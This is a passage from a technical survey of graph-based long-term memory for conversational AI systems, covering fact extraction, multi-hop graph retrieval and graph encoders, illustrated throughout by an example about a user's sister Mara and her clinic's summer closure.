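| "If the funding comes through, Mara will work at Bergen General." | (Mara, works at, Bergen General) | the condition |
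| "I think the clinic shuts on 3 July." | (Halden clinic, shuts for summer on, 3 July) | the doubt |
| "Mara's boss told her the clinic shuts on 3 July." | (Halden clinic, shuts for summer on, 3 July) | who said it |
| "Mara left the clinic because of the night shifts." | (Mara, left, Halden clinic) | the reason |
| "Mara did her training after she started at the clinic." | (Mara, did, training) | the order of events |

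Losing the condition does the most harm, because the triple is false until the funding comes through. The triples for the second and third sentences are identical, although the boss is probably more reliable than the user's guess.

In *Extracting Triples from Dialogues for Conversational Social Agents*, Vossen, Báez Santamaría and colleagues (2024) handle doubt and denial with extra fields for certainty, polarity (whether the speaker affirms or denies the claim) and sentiment. "Bob might be from England" becomes (Bob, be from, England) with a certainty of 0.5. This works well when the sentence contains a word like "might", but people often imply their answers. In one example, a speaker asked whether they want to live in New York replies that the city is too busy and loud. The extractor has to infer that this means no and estimate how firm the no is.

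The extractor can also store false facts when it mistakes who said something. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the assistant recalls support from the user's friends Linda and Mark. The user's reply names the friends as Linda and Joseph, but the extractor stores Mark. In another example, the user has become fascinated by parrots and is reconsidering an earlier dislike of them, but the extractor stores "dislikes parrots".

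Events with several participants or details are also a problem, because a conventional graph splits them into separate triples. Zhou and Han give the example of Bob, who spends five days in Tokyo in March 2024 to attend a symposium at Tokyo University. A conventional graph needs five triples for this, including (Bob, stay duration, five days) and (Bob, stay in, Tokyo). To answer a question about the trip, the system has to find the right triples and combine them. If Bob later returns to Tokyo for two days, the graph contains two durations, and neither is tied to a particular trip. We could fix this by adding a node for each trip and attaching the details to it, but then the extractor has to identify which details belong to the same trip.

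### Larger units of memory

Several newer systems keep more of the original statement. EMem stores Bob's trip as one sentence that includes the place, date and purpose, along with the turns it came from. A second call to a language model then picks out the event's participants and other details, which become nodes attached to the sentence. The search uses no relations on the edges, so they show only that Mara and the Halden clinic belong to the same event, not that she works there. The reader has to learn that from the sentence, which gives it more to interpret but leaves the extractor less to get right.

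ContextFact stores each fact with context, such as a reason or an outcome, that can come from many turns later in the session. Huang and colleagues tested whether this context was useful by splitting the same memories into single sentences and into short atomic facts. The complete memories gave more accurate answers on LoCoMo than either split version at all four limits they tried, from 500 to 4,000 tokens of evidence. All three versions came from the same store, so none started with better information. The test used ordinary search without the graph, so it supports larger units of memory whether or not a graph connects them.

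*HyperMem* (Yue, Hu and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, uses hyperedges, which can join any number of nodes, while an ordinary edge joins two. Its hyperedges group the facts from one episode of conversation, and the episodes that share a topic. They don't join the details within a fact, so Bob, Tokyo, the symposium and the date would still sit in the fact's text. Grouping by topic can bring together sessions that are months apart, but it depends on the model identifying what they have in common. If the user mentioned the clinic's closure while talking about a doctor's appointment, the model might never group it with the topic of Mara's job.

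| System | How it might store session 9 | What could connect this to session 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| G-Long | (Mara, works at, Halden clinic), with an importance score and timestamps | a shared node for the clinic |
| MemORAI | the same triple with its turn numbers, plus the turns themselves | a shared node for the clinic |
| EMem | one sentence saying that Mara started at the Halden clinic, with the date and source turns | identical or similar nodes for the clinic |
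| HyperMem | a fact inside an episode about Mara's new job | a shared topic |
| ContextFact | a short account of the new job, with any reasons or outcomes the user gave | an entity record for the clinic |

Larger units still leave things out because a model has rewritten the dialogue. *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) argues that extracted facts make the right memory easier to find, but that a system that stores only these facts permanently loses fine details. It also points out that using one fixed prompt for very different kinds of conversation makes some facts much more detailed than others. A pointer to the source turn lets the system recover the details of any fact it extracted, but if the extractor missed the summer closure, the system has no pointer to it.

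### How accurate are extractors?

In December 2024, Vossen and colleagues tested six extractors, including a hand-written grammar and the language model Llama 3.2. On 88 simple statements such as "I have three white cats", the grammar got the whole triple right 51% of the time, a fine-tuned BERT model 45% and Llama 3.2 13%. The ranking is weak evidence of which method is better, because they had tuned the grammar to this test set but hadn't worked on Llama's prompt.

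The results on real exchanges were far worse. The researchers chose 179 exchanges of three turns each, in which the parts of a fact could be spread over different turns. Their best model for this task, which used BERT, got 3.3% of the complete triples right, and 1.3% where the exchange contained references such as "the city" for New York. It found the right subject 68% of the time, mainly because the subject was often "I" or "you", but the right object only 26% of the time and the right relation 18%.

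All six extractors scored zero on 34 statements about family and friends, the same kind of statement as "Mara is my sister" in our example, but the scoring was strict about wording. The answer key has "my best friend is he" as (Lenka, best-friend-is, he), and an extractor that wrote (he, best friend of, Lenka) would presumably have failed. Human annotators didn't fully agree about the three-turn exchanges either, with an F1 of 0.77 between pairs of annotators for whole triples in a pilot.

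HaluMem, from November 2025, is a better guide to current memory systems. Chen and colleagues checked these systems against about 15,000 labelled memory points in each of two datasets. They found that the systems made errors when extracting and updating memories, and these errors built up and carried over into the answers.

Kang and colleagues report much better extraction results for MemReader on HaluMem's Medium set, with a recall of 96.6% and an F1 of 98.2%. Four of the six authors also worked on HaluMem, so a test by another group would be useful. We can't treat the rise from 3.3% to 96.6% as progress on one task, because HaluMem's memory points are plain statements, and a system can score well on them without choosing the right relation label or merging the right nodes.

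Facts can also be lost to simple formatting errors. Pham and colleagues counted how often a model's output didn't follow the required format, usually because of a missing bracket or a stray quotation mark. This happened in 74% of A-Mem's outputs on both LoCoMo and LongMemEval. The rates were 2% and 9% for Mem0's graph version, and 4% and 2% for MemORAI. MemORAI discards malformed outputs, including any facts in them that were correct.

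Choi and colleagues replaced the large language model that extracted triples with a fine-tuned model of 8 billion parameters and got replies of almost the same quality on 50 test cases. However, they measured quality by word overlap with reference replies, which is a poor test of whether the triples were right. Another of their experiments suggests that extraction matters a lot. When they kept HippoRAG's ranking method but replaced its triples with G-Long's, Recall@5 rose from 0.46 to 0.86 on 50 LongMemEval questions.

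Huang and colleagues found a much smaller effect in ContextFact. Switching the model that built the memories changed accuracy on LoCoMo by 0.7 to 1.9 points, while switching the reader changed it by 6.8 to 8.1 points. With Opus 5.5 as the reader, accuracy was 93.6% using memories written by the much smaller Qwen3.5-27B and 94.0% using Opus's own. The most likely explanation for the two papers' different results is that HippoRAG's extraction looks for named entities, which are scarce in conversation. Once a system extracts facts in a form that suits dialogue, a stronger extraction model adds little, at least on LoCoMo.

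### What extraction errors do to a chain

A chain needs all of its facts, so even a low error rate can break many chains. If the system extracts each fact correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, it extracts all the facts in a three-fact chain correctly with probability p³. That is 0.73 when p is 0.9, and 0.51 when p is 0.8. With MemReader's recall of 96.6%, it would be 0.90.

Facts that mention the same entity must also connect to the same node. Mara's chain has two such joins, one at Mara and one at the clinic. If the system gets each join right with probability q, the whole chain is intact with probability p³q², which is 0.66 when p = 0.9 and q = 0.95.

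Real errors aren't independent, because they often have a common cause. A user who speaks vaguely about Mara in one session will probably do so in others, and a prompt that makes the extractor ignore workplaces will affect every chain that includes one. For a given p, errors break fewer chains when they fall on the same ones, since one missing fact is enough to break a chain. When p is 0.9, a three-fact chain stays intact 90% of the time if the errors always coincide and 70% of the time if they never do. When p is 0.8, those figures are 80% and 40%.

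The figures from Vossen and colleagues show this clustering within single triples for simple statements, but hardly at all for three-turn exchanges. On the simple statements, the grammar found the right subject 77% of the time, the right object 68% and the right relation 56%. If these errors were independent, it would have got 29% of the triples completely right, but it got 51%. On the three-turn exchanges, the same calculation gives 3.2% for the BERT model, which scored 3.3%. None of these studies measured whether errors also cluster across the separate facts in a chain.

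Average extraction accuracy can be a poor guide to multi-hop questions, because p also varies with the kind of fact. The grammar extracted all 13 statements about locations correctly, 71% of those about professions and none of those about family and friends. A chain with one fact of each kind would therefore never survive, even though the average of the three rates, 57%, predicts a survival rate of 19% (0.57³).

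Repetition makes a fact more likely to reach the graph. If the user mentions each fact twice and the extractor has an independent 80% chance of catching it each time, the probability of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.2² = 0.96. The three-fact chain is then complete 88% of the time instead of 51%. In practice the gain will be smaller, because the second mention is often vaguer ("she's at work") and the extractor may make the same mistake twice. Each mention also gives the extractor another chance to store something false. People tend to repeat important facts, such as where a sister works, but may mention the date of a summer closure only once.

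## How does a system find a chain of facts in a graph?

Suppose the extractor has put all three facts about Mara in the store. When the user asks, "From when is my sister off work?", the system still has to find them, and the reader can use only what the search returns.

### Why flat search misses the middle fact

Flat search has a fair chance of finding two of the three sentences. "Mara is my sister" shares a word with the question, and "The Halden clinic shuts for the summer on 3 July" has a date and is about time off. The middle sentence, "Mara has started at the Halden clinic," has little in common with the question, which asks about a holiday and doesn't mention Mara or the clinic. Over 20 sessions the user has probably said many things that look more relevant, such as "I'm off work on Friday" or "My sister loves the summer", and these can easily fill the top ten results.

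Mara and the clinic are what *DeFT-RAG* (2026) calls bridge entities, because the chain passes through them but the question never names them. The paper tested flat search on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each need two to four facts from Wikipedia. For the three-hop questions, a single search found the whole chain only 7% of the time. *Panini* (2026) describes how failed searches often return many passages about the first entity but miss the one that leads to the next.

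Flat search has the same problem with conversations. *MOSAIC* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, counted both single facts and complete chains over 784 answerable questions. At the tightest cutoff, the search found 60% of the required facts but only 28% of the complete chains. At the loosest, it found 87% of the facts and 68% of the chains.

Some multi-hop questions have no bridge, though. Answering "Which cities has Mara visited?" may take five facts, but each mentions Mara, so flat search can find them one by one. If a benchmark counts many such questions as multi-hop, its multi-hop score depends less on following chains.

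### Seeds and expansion

A graph search can go wrong at its first step, when it matches the question to seed nodes. The original *HippoRAG* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2024) used a language model to pick out the named entities in the question, then matched each one to the node with the most similar embedding. The question about Mara contains no names, so this method has almost nothing to match.

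In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) also tried matching the whole question to nodes and to triples. Their system, HippoRAG 2, uses triples by default. Matching to triples suits our example, because (Mara, sister of, user) resembles the question and supplies both Mara and the user as seeds. A language model then removes triples that look irrelevant, such as (user, off work on, Friday). If no triples are left, the system uses flat search instead. MemORAI looks for seeds by comparing the question with topic summaries, entity descriptions and relation descriptions, all at once.

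Expansion from Mara's node needs two hops to reach 3 July, and it also retrieves everything else within two hops. If every node had 20 neighbours, two hops would retrieve up to 420 nodes and three hops up to 8,420. Systems therefore limit the expansion. The baseline in *Where Did the Evidence Go?* (2026) expands two hops from its ten best seeds and keeps at most 12 neighbours for each, or 120 in all. Oddly, it does this for factual and temporal questions but not for multi-hop ones. For those, it splits the question into parts and adds the turns on either side of each match.

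Peng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, instead look for the cheapest path from a seed to each piece of dialogue:

cost = (1 − cosine of seed and question) + cost of each edge + a small penalty per hop

An edge's length is usually 1 minus its own cosine with the question, and PRISM halves the length of time edges for "when" questions. A path that starts from a seed with a cosine of 0.7 and crosses a time edge with a cosine of 0.4 would have a length of 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, or 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 for a "when" question, plus the remaining steps. In an example from Peng and colleagues, Melanie switched from clarinet to violin after a moving recital. The passage about the recital doesn't resemble the question "Why did Melanie switch from clarinet to violin?", but a causal edge leads to that passage. However, each of PRISM's paths can cross only one such relation, so a longer chain needs a second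 seed further along.

### Personalised PageRank

Expansion treats a node as either in or out. Personalised PageRank gives every node a score, based on an imaginary walker who starts at a seed and follows edges at random, but sometimes jumps back to a seed. Lau, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Static Graph*, write the update as

v(k+1) = (1 − d) · s + d · v(k) · T

Here v(k) lists the probability that the walker is at each node after k steps, and s lists the starting probabilities, which are zero except at the seeds. T gives the probability of moving from each node to each of its neighbours, and d is the probability of following an edge instead of jumping back to a seed. HippoRAG sets d to 0.5.

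An example graph has four nodes in a row: the user, Mara, the Halden clinic and 3 July. Mara is the only seed, and the walker can follow edges in both directions.

| | User | Mara | Halden clinic | 3 July |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After one step | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |
| After two steps | 0.125 | 0.688 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| Final scores | 0.156 | 0.622 | 0.178 | 0.044 |

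In the first step, half of the probability jumps back to Mara and the other half splits evenly between her two neighbours. In the second step, half of the clinic's 0.25 follows its edges, and half of that reaches 3 July, so the date gets a score of 0.063 although it has nothing in common with the question.

HippoRAG scores a passage by adding up the scores of the nodes it mentions. The sentence about the summer closure gets 0.178 + 0.044 = 0.222. Any sentence that mentions Mara gets at least 0.622, so "Mara hates olives" would rank higher. With d at 0.5 and one seed, the seed keeps at least half of the total in any graph, so the scores reflect closeness to the seed more than usefulness for the question. HippoRAG 2 partly corrects this by making passages nodes too and giving each passage a starting weight based on its similarity to the question.

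On documents, the method finds complete chains more often than flat search. Lau and colleagues compared HippoRAG 2 with flat search using the same embedding model, and counted how often the top five passages included all the evidence. On MuSiQue, this happened for 30.5% of questions with HippoRAG 2 and 21.1% with flat search. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of Wikipedia questions, the figures were 66.1% and 41.6%. 2WikiMultiHopQA is built around named entities, which the 2024 HippoRAG paper says suits the method particularly well. The method is less suited to conversations that often use words like "she" and "there" in place of names.

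### When one node touches everything

In a dialogue, almost every turn involves one of the speakers, so a speaker's node becomes a hub with links to most of the conversation. *GAAMA* (Paul, Sharma and Sareen, 2026) reports speakers linked to as many as 336 nodes in LoCoMo's conversations. Expanding from such a node brings in nearly everything the speaker ever talked about, so it barely narrows the search.

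PageRank degrades more gradually. Suppose the user is also a seed in the toy graph, with half of the starting weight, and has 299 other neighbours that lead nowhere else. The final score for 3 July falls from 0.044 to 0.019, while 63% of the probability ends up on the user and those 299 neighbours. The date still scores higher than each of those neighbours, but it has less of an advantage over passages that merely sound relevant. In HippoRAG 2's searches on MuSiQue, Lau and colleagues found that the 1% of nodes with the strongest connections received 45.7% of the probability.

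GAAMA's remedy is to have no nodes for people at all. It links facts and turns through topics instead, and no topic had more than 28 links. But names and dates then appear only in the text, so the path from Mara to the clinic to 3 July no longer exists. The system can make the connection only if it filed the two facts under a shared topic. GAAMA also limits the influence of the graph when it ranks memories:

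score = belief × (0.1 × PageRank + 1.0 × similarity)

Belief is a number up to 1 that measures how well the dialogue supports the memory, and the other two terms are scaled to a maximum of 1. The PageRank term can therefore add at most 0.1, which is enough to reorder memories with similar embeddings but not to retrieve one that looks irrelevant. When Paul and colleagues replaced GAAMA's facts, topics and summaries of patterns with ordinary triples, its score on LoCoMo fell by 3.0 points. They attribute most of that loss to missing content, especially dates, so we can't tell from the comparison how much harm the hubs did.

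MemORAI keeps the people in the graph but weights the edges by their similarity to the question, so the walker is more likely to take a relevant one. If one of the user's 300 edges has a similarity of 0.6 and the others have 0.2, the chance of taking that edge rises from 0.3% to 1.0%, so the walker still takes a different edge 99% of the time. Pham and colleagues also measured only small gains from the weighting, which raised evidence recall for the top ten turns by 2.7 points on LoCoMo and 1.9 on LongMemEval. Running PageRank only on the seeds and their immediate neighbours, instead of the whole graph, helped more, raising recall on LoCoMo from 52% to 65%.

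Lau and colleagues' own system, CatRAG, has a language model rate the edges leaving the seeds from 0 to 10, then removes those rated 3 or lower and multiplies the weight of the best by five. This reduced the hubs' share of the probability only from 45.7% to 42.5%, but the share of MuSiQue questions with complete evidence rose from 30.5% to 34.6%. The ratings apply only to the first hop, so they could favour the edge from Mara to the clinic but not the one from the clinic to the date.

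The simplest remedy is to discount a node according to how many links it has. The original HippoRAG divides a seed's starting weight by the number of passages that mention it, so an entity in 3 passages counts 100 times as much as one in 300. *MemGraphRAG* (2026) uses 1/log(degree + 1) for some of its starting weights, where a node's degree is its number of links. With natural logarithms, this gives 0.72 for 3 links and 0.18 for 300, so the first node counts only four times as much as the second. *LiteRAG* (2026) also uses a logarithm but reduces the penalty when the search stays within one group of related nodes. All these discounts treat a well-connected node as uninformative. If the user talks about Mara every week, her node will be discounted too, even when it is the one the search needs.

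### A scoring rule worked through

*Entity-Memory Graph Retrieval Improves Evidence Coverage in Long-Conversation Question Answering* (Sun, 2026) uses a rule that combines a discount with ordinary similarity. Its graph has a node for each turn and each entity. It links entities to the turns that mention them, speakers to the turns they speak, and each turn to the turns just before and after it.

If the question matches n entities in the graph, an exact match with entity e is worth

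h(e) = 1 / (n · ln(1 + degree of e))

Each turn gets the highest score among its matched entities, or 0.25 times that score if its only match is a speaker. If half the score of an adjacent turn is higher than the turn's own score, it replaces that score. The final score is 0.3 times this entity score plus 0.7 times the cosine similarity between the turn and the question.

Suppose a question names the Halden clinic, which has 3 links in the graph, and a speaker, who has 300. We can compare a turn next to a mention of the clinic with a turn elsewhere that matches the question only through its speaker.

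| | Next to a clinic mention | Speaker match only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of the match | 1 / (2 ln 4) = 0.361 | 1 / (2 ln 301) = 0.088 |
| Entity score | 0.5 × 0.361 = 0.180 | 0.25 × 0.088 = 0.022 |
| Cosine | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Final score | 0.054 + 0.175 = 0.229 | 0.007 + 0.196 = 0.203 |

Cosine similarity alone would rank the speaker's turn first, but the graph puts the turn beside the clinic mention ahead of it. This happens only if that turn's cosine similarity is no more than about 0.07 lower.

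Neighbouring turns matter in dialogue because people often name a thing in one turn and give the detail in the next. One LoCoMo question asks which classes Evan joined in mid-August 2023. Flat search missed the relevant turn, and the reader answered "winter activities". The graph search found that turn and the two after it, and the reader correctly answered "Painting classes". Over the whole benchmark, Sun found higher evidence recall with the graph search but no clear improvement in the answers.

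However, this rule doesn't follow chains, because it passes scores from a matched entity to its turns and their neighbours, but never from one entity to another. If the user asks when "my sister" is off work, no score passes from Mara to the clinic and then to session 20. A system can therefore benefit from searching a graph without doing any multi-hop search.

### Letting the model choose the next step

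All the searches so far follow rules fixed in advance. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (Ji, Li and Hooi, 2026) argues that this is the main weakness of earlier systems, because what the search finds can't change where it looks next. In the paper's system, MRAgent, a language model reads the results of each step and decides how to continue.

MRAgent's graph has cues, tags and contents. Cues are keywords such as names, contents are memories of events or facts, and a tag is a short label for the connection between a cue and a content. The model can go from a cue to its tags, from a cue and a tag to the content, or back from a content to its other cues. With some invented tags, the search for Mara's holiday might go like this:

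1. The question matches the cue "sister", which has the tags "family" and "birthday present". The model chooses "family", reads session 1 and picks up the cue "Mara".
2. Mara's tags include "new job", "cooking" and "old flat". The model chooses "new job", reads session 9 and picks up the cue "Halden clinic".
3. The clinic has the tag "summer closure". The model reads session 20, decides that it has enough evidence and stops.

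The model reads the tags before it opens any memories, so for a cue with many links it reads a list of short labels instead of hundreds of turns. It can also make connections that the graph doesn't contain. In one example, the question is what Caroline was doing around the time of one of Nate's video game tournaments. No edge links Caroline to the tournament, so following edges from the tournament never reaches her. MRAgent infers that the tournament was in July and then searches for what Caroline did that month.

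Ji and colleagues prove that, with two or more retrievals, a model that bases each one on the results of the last can compute everything that a model with a fixed list of retrievals can, and more. The proof doesn't show that tasks requiring this ability are common in conversation, so their measurements on LoCoMo are more informative. MRAgent took an average of 3.2 rounds for multi-hop questions and 2.1 for single-hop ones, and the last round that found anything useful came at 2.7 and 1.3, respectively. Multi-hop questions seem to need the extra steps, although some may require several separate facts rather than a chain.

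The model must read and decide in each round, so long chains make the user wait. It can also discard the right tag, and a vague tag such as "catching up" would not lead it to session 9. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that MRAgent never updates or consolidates its memories, so after session 26 the model would have to infer that Mara's old job had ended.

### Graphs without extracted facts

A system can also build a graph without extracting any facts. In *SGMem* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are the original sentences and the pieces of dialogue that contain them. Standard software splits the text into sentences, and the system links each sentence to the few others most similar to it. Building this graph requires no language model, so no extractor can drop the summer closure as unimportant.

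The links can form a chain through shared words. "Mara is my sister" resembles "Mara has started at the Halden clinic", which resembles the sentence about the closure. But similarity can just as easily link session 1 to "Mara is my best friend's name too". Systems are typically set to keep only one to three neighbours per sentence, so the useful link may be left out.

At question time, SGMem finds up to 15 sentences that resemble the question, adds their neighbours in the graph and returns the pieces of dialogue with the highest scores. A piece's score is the average similarity between the question and the piece's retrieved sentences, including neighbours. The graph therefore affects which sentences the system considers, but the ranking still depends on resemblance to the question. Suppose a session has one retrieved sentence with a cosine similarity of 0.6. If the search adds a neighbour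 from that session with a similarity of 0.2, the session's score falls to 0.4. Adding the middle fact of a chain can therefore lower the rank of the session that contains it. This may help explain why following more links didn't help. On LoCoMo, accuracy fell with each additional hop, and on LongMemEval one hop gave only a small gain.

### Following the chain with repeated searches

Flat search can also follow a chain if the system searches more than once and rewrites the question each time. It could first search for "Who is my sister?" and find Mara, then search for "Where does Mara work?", and finally "When does the Halden clinic close for the summer?" Each new question closely resembles the sentence that answers it, so the middle fact is no longer hard to find. *DeFT-RAG* works this way, with sub-questions that make sense on their own.

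*BridgeRAG* (2026) keeps the original question but changes how it judges candidates for the second hop. A language model rates the usefulness of one candidate at a time, given the question and the best passage from the first search. If that passage were session 9, the closure of the Halden clinic would rate higher than the closure of a school. *BridgeRAG* needs no graph, but it can only choose among candidates that a search has already returned.

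A system that searches repeatedly also needs a rule for when to stop. In *Where Did the Evidence Go?*, a planner turns a multi-hop question into up to four pieces of evidence to look for, and the system searches again for each one it hasn't found. To mark a piece as found, the system must cite a specific item from the search results. Without a check like this, if the system got "Where does Mara work?" wrong, every later search would be about the wrong employer.

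The 2024 HippoRAG paper compared HippoRAG, which searches its graph once, with IRCoT, an earlier method that alternates between flat search and written reasoning. The figures below are Recall@5 on three sets of Wikipedia questions, all with the same embedding model.

| Method | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultiHopQA | HotpotQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One flat search | 49.2% | 68.2% | 79.3% |
| Repeated flat search (IRCoT) | 53.7% | 74.4% | 82.0% |
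| One graph search (HippoRAG) | 51.9% | 89.1% | 77.7% |
| IRCoT with HippoRAG as its search | 57.6% | 93.9% | 83.0% |

Repeated flat search beat the graph on two of the three sets, although Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues report that a HippoRAG search was 6 to 13 times faster. Combining the two worked best on all three sets, probably because rewriting the question and following stored links find different missing facts.

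## Can a graph encoder give the model the structure directly?

Even when a graph search finds all three facts about Mara, most systems then serialize them back into a sequence of tokens for the reader, such as "Mara, sister of, user; Mara, works at, Halden clinic; Halden clinic, shuts for summer on, 3 July". The Halden clinic was one node with two edges in the graph, but its name appears twice in the text, so the reader has to use attention to match the two mentions and join the facts.

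Serialization keeps every edge but imposes an order that the graph doesn't have. Ten triples can be written in 10! orders, or about 3.6 million. *GraphSOS* (2025) reports that changing only the order of the nodes and edges affected the performance of every model tested.

Models partly rebuild the graph from the text. *SLASH the Sink* (2026) found attention heads in the middle layers of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and other models that connect the descriptions of edges starting from the same node. The signal was weak because most of the attention went to a "sink", a token that attracts attention without holding relevant content. In Mara's case, the pattern would connect her job to her being the user's sister, since both triples start from Mara, but it would miss the clinic's closure, because that triple starts from a different node.

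A graph encoder avoids the ordering problem because it works directly on nodes and edges. Each layer updates every node's vector with information from its neighbours, so after two layers the vector can reflect nodes two edges away. However, the language model was trained on word embeddings, and the encoder's vectors come from a different space. Developers usually train a projection on paired examples to convert these vectors into the word embedding space, according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026).

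### From memory networks to G-Retriever

Researchers have been giving models triples as vectors for about ten years. Key-value memory networks (2016) stored each triple's subject and relation as a key and its object as the value, and used attention to read them. GraphDialog (2020), built for tasks such as booking a restaurant, encoded a knowledge base as a graph and let the dialogue model take several hops across it. SURGE (2023) used a graph network to select the triples relevant to a conversation, then adjusted the language model's word embeddings to reflect them.

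*G-Retriever* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2024) gives the reader the graph both as a vector and as text. The system finds a small connected part of a large graph, and a graph encoder turns it into node vectors. The system averages these into one vector, which a projector (a small neural network) converts into a graph token. The reader, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, receives this token together with the same part of the graph written out as text. The reader is frozen, so training changes only the graph encoder and the projector.

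On WebQSP, a set of questions about a large knowledge graph, G-Retriever's first answer was right 70.5% of the time. This fell to 57.0% without the text and 54.6% without the graph encoder. One vector seems too small to hold a whole graph. When He and colleagues asked a model given only the graph vector to list the nodes and edges supporting its answers, 31% of the nodes and 12% of the edges it listed were in the graph. For G-Retriever, 77% of the nodes and 76% of the edges were.

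### Triples as keys and values in attention

Other methods give each triple its own entry in the reader's attention instead of using a single summary vector. In *KBLaM* (2024), an encoder converts each triple into a key and a value, and small trained adapters fit these to every attention layer of the reader. *SR-KI* (2025) builds on the same idea, using the subject and relation for the key and the object for the value. The sum over tokens in the earlier attention formula then gains one term for each triple.

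A query about Mara's job can now match the key (Mara, works at) and retrieve the value "Halden clinic". The reader still has to follow the hops in sequence, as it does with plain text, because these methods store each fact separately and don't encode the path between facts. The triples don't attend to one another, and no triple's vector contains information about its neighbours.

The lookup also works in only one direction. The triple (Mara, sister of, user) has "user" as its value, so a query about the user's sister could match the key and return "user" instead of "Mara". The store would need a second triple, (user, has sister, Mara), to answer that query.

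This design's advantage is that it can hold many facts. According to *AtlasKV* (2025), the time KBLaM's attention takes is proportional to (M + N) × N × D, where M is the number of triples, N the number of prompt tokens and D the vector length. With 10,000 triples and a 100-token prompt, each layer compares about a million pairs. If the same triples took ten tokens each as text, each layer would compare about 5 billion.

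### How QGMem makes a graph token

*Event-Centric Memory with Query-Aware Graph Augmentation for Long-Term Conversational Agents* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies G-Retriever's design to dialogue. Its system, QGMem, stores short memories that each contain one fact. For each question, it builds a small graph from these memories instead of keeping a graph of the whole conversation.

1. **Retrieval.** QGMem searches its memories by shared words, by embeddings, and by the people, places and dates in the question. A reranker then picks the best ten.
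2. **Graph.** Each memory supplies one triple, whose edge runs from subject to object, and nodes with the same label merge. The graph has at most ten edges and 20 nodes.
3. **Embeddings.** A sentence encoder gives each node and each relation a vector of 768 numbers.
4. **Encoding.** Four layers of a graph encoder pass information along the edges.
5. **Projection.** QGMem averages the node vectors, and a projector converts the average into one graph token of 4,096 numbers.
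6. **Answer.** The frozen reader receives the graph token, the ten memories as text and the question.

In each layer, a node i attends to the nodes with edges pointing to it. For an edge e from node j to node i, one attention head computes

η_ie = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j + W_E r_e) / √d

α_ie = exp(η_ie) / Σ_e′ exp(η_ie′)

new h_i = Γ(W_0 h_i + Σ_e α_ie (W_V h_j + W_E r_e))

Here h_i and h_j are the node vectors, r_e is the relation's embedding, d is the size of each head, and the W terms are matrices learned in training. The layer joins the results of its four heads, then applies Γ, another learned transformation. If the user's node has incoming edges from Mara (sister of) and Jon (brother of), with scores of 2 and 0, the weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the user's new vector reflects Mara much more than Jon.

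The formula sends information only from subject to object. In Mara's case, the clinic's vector incorporates Mara's in the first layer, and the vector for 3 July incorporates both by the second. But the date's vector never receives the fact that Mara is the user's sister, because that edge runs from Mara to the user. If the extractor had written (user, has sister, Mara) instead, information from the whole chain could reach the date in three layers.

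After the last layer, QGMem computes

g = (1/|V|) Σ_i h_i

z = W_2 σ(W_1 g + b_1) + b_2

where |V| is the number of nodes, σ is a nonlinear function, b_1 and b_2 are learned vectors, and z is the graph token.

Averaging makes it hard to preserve who is connected to what. For example, two graphs could have the same four nodes, but in one Mara works at the Halden clinic and Jon at Bergen General, while in the other they have swapped jobs. Each workplace has a single incoming edge, so that edge has an attention weight of 1. If Γ were linear, the sum of the node vectors would be identical in both graphs, and so would the graph token. The token can differ only through nonlinear steps inside Γ, and training has to make that difference large enough to be useful.

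The question doesn't directly affect the token either. It determines which ten memories go into the graph, but the encoder doesn't receive it, so two questions that retrieve the same ten memories produce the same token. In a graph of 20 nodes, the date that answers the question makes up 5% of the average, the same as every other node.

Liu and colleagues trained the encoder and projector on ConvoMem, a separate benchmark of conversations. They ran QGMem on 2,138 questions about facts stated by the user, facts stated by the assistant and facts that changed, then kept the 1,634 examples that it answered correctly and set some of them aside for validation and testing. The target was a short piece of structured text (JSON) with a reasoning path and an answer. Training minimises

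J = −(1/T) Σ log p(a_j | a_<j, q, [z, text])

where a_j is the next token of the target, a_<j the target tokens before it, q the question and T the total number of target tokens. The loss falls whenever the token makes the target more likely, whether or not the token contains anything about the edges.

### What the token adds to the scores

Every system in the main comparison uses Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, as its reader. The scores are percentages from a judge model or from BEAM's own scoring method. The two rows for conflicting facts come from MemoryAgentBench's FactConsolidation questions.

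| Benchmark | Best other system | QGMem | QGMem without graph token | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LoCoMo | 74.47 | 82.77 | 81.80 | −0.97 |
| LongMemEval-S | 56.42 | 62.14 | 55.08 | −7.06 |
| Conflicting facts, single-hop | 75.92 | 78.10 | 70.29 | −7.81 |
| Conflicting facts, multi-hop | 6.50 | 12.50 | 9.10 | −3.40 |
| BEAM, 100,000 tokens | 31.61 | 35.31 | 35.75 | +0.44 |
| BEAM, 500,000 tokens | 33.50 | 38.91 | 34.00 | −4.91 |
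| Average | | 51.62 | 47.67 | −3.95 |

QGMem adds the token after the search has finished, so these changes reflect only how well the reader uses the evidence. Without the token, QGMem would score below the best other system on LongMemEval-S and on single-hop conflicts. On LoCoMo, the token accounts for only about one point of QGMem's 25-point lead over plain retrieval from the dialogue, which scores 57.93.

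Other parts of the system matter more on average. Removing the memories that hold one fact each lowers the score by 7.43 points, and removing the reranker lowers it by 5.23. Removing the records of how facts changed lowers it by 2.08, and simplifying the search before reranking lowers it by 1.44.

If the token works by showing the reader how facts connect, multi-hop questions should benefit most. The results for conflicting facts don't settle whether they do. Removing the token lowers the single-hop score by more than twice as many points as the multi-hop score. But QGMem answers few multi-hop questions correctly, so the 3.40-point drop there is 27% of its correct answers, compared with 10% for single-hop questions. With 400 multi-hop questions in the set, that is a drop from 50 correct answers to about 36. LoCoMo's multi-hop results would help, but the ablation gives only overall scores.

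The spread that Liu and colleagues report for most benchmarks comes from running the judge ten times. It doesn't include variation between training runs, which could be large with so few training examples.

### Would any trained vector do as well?

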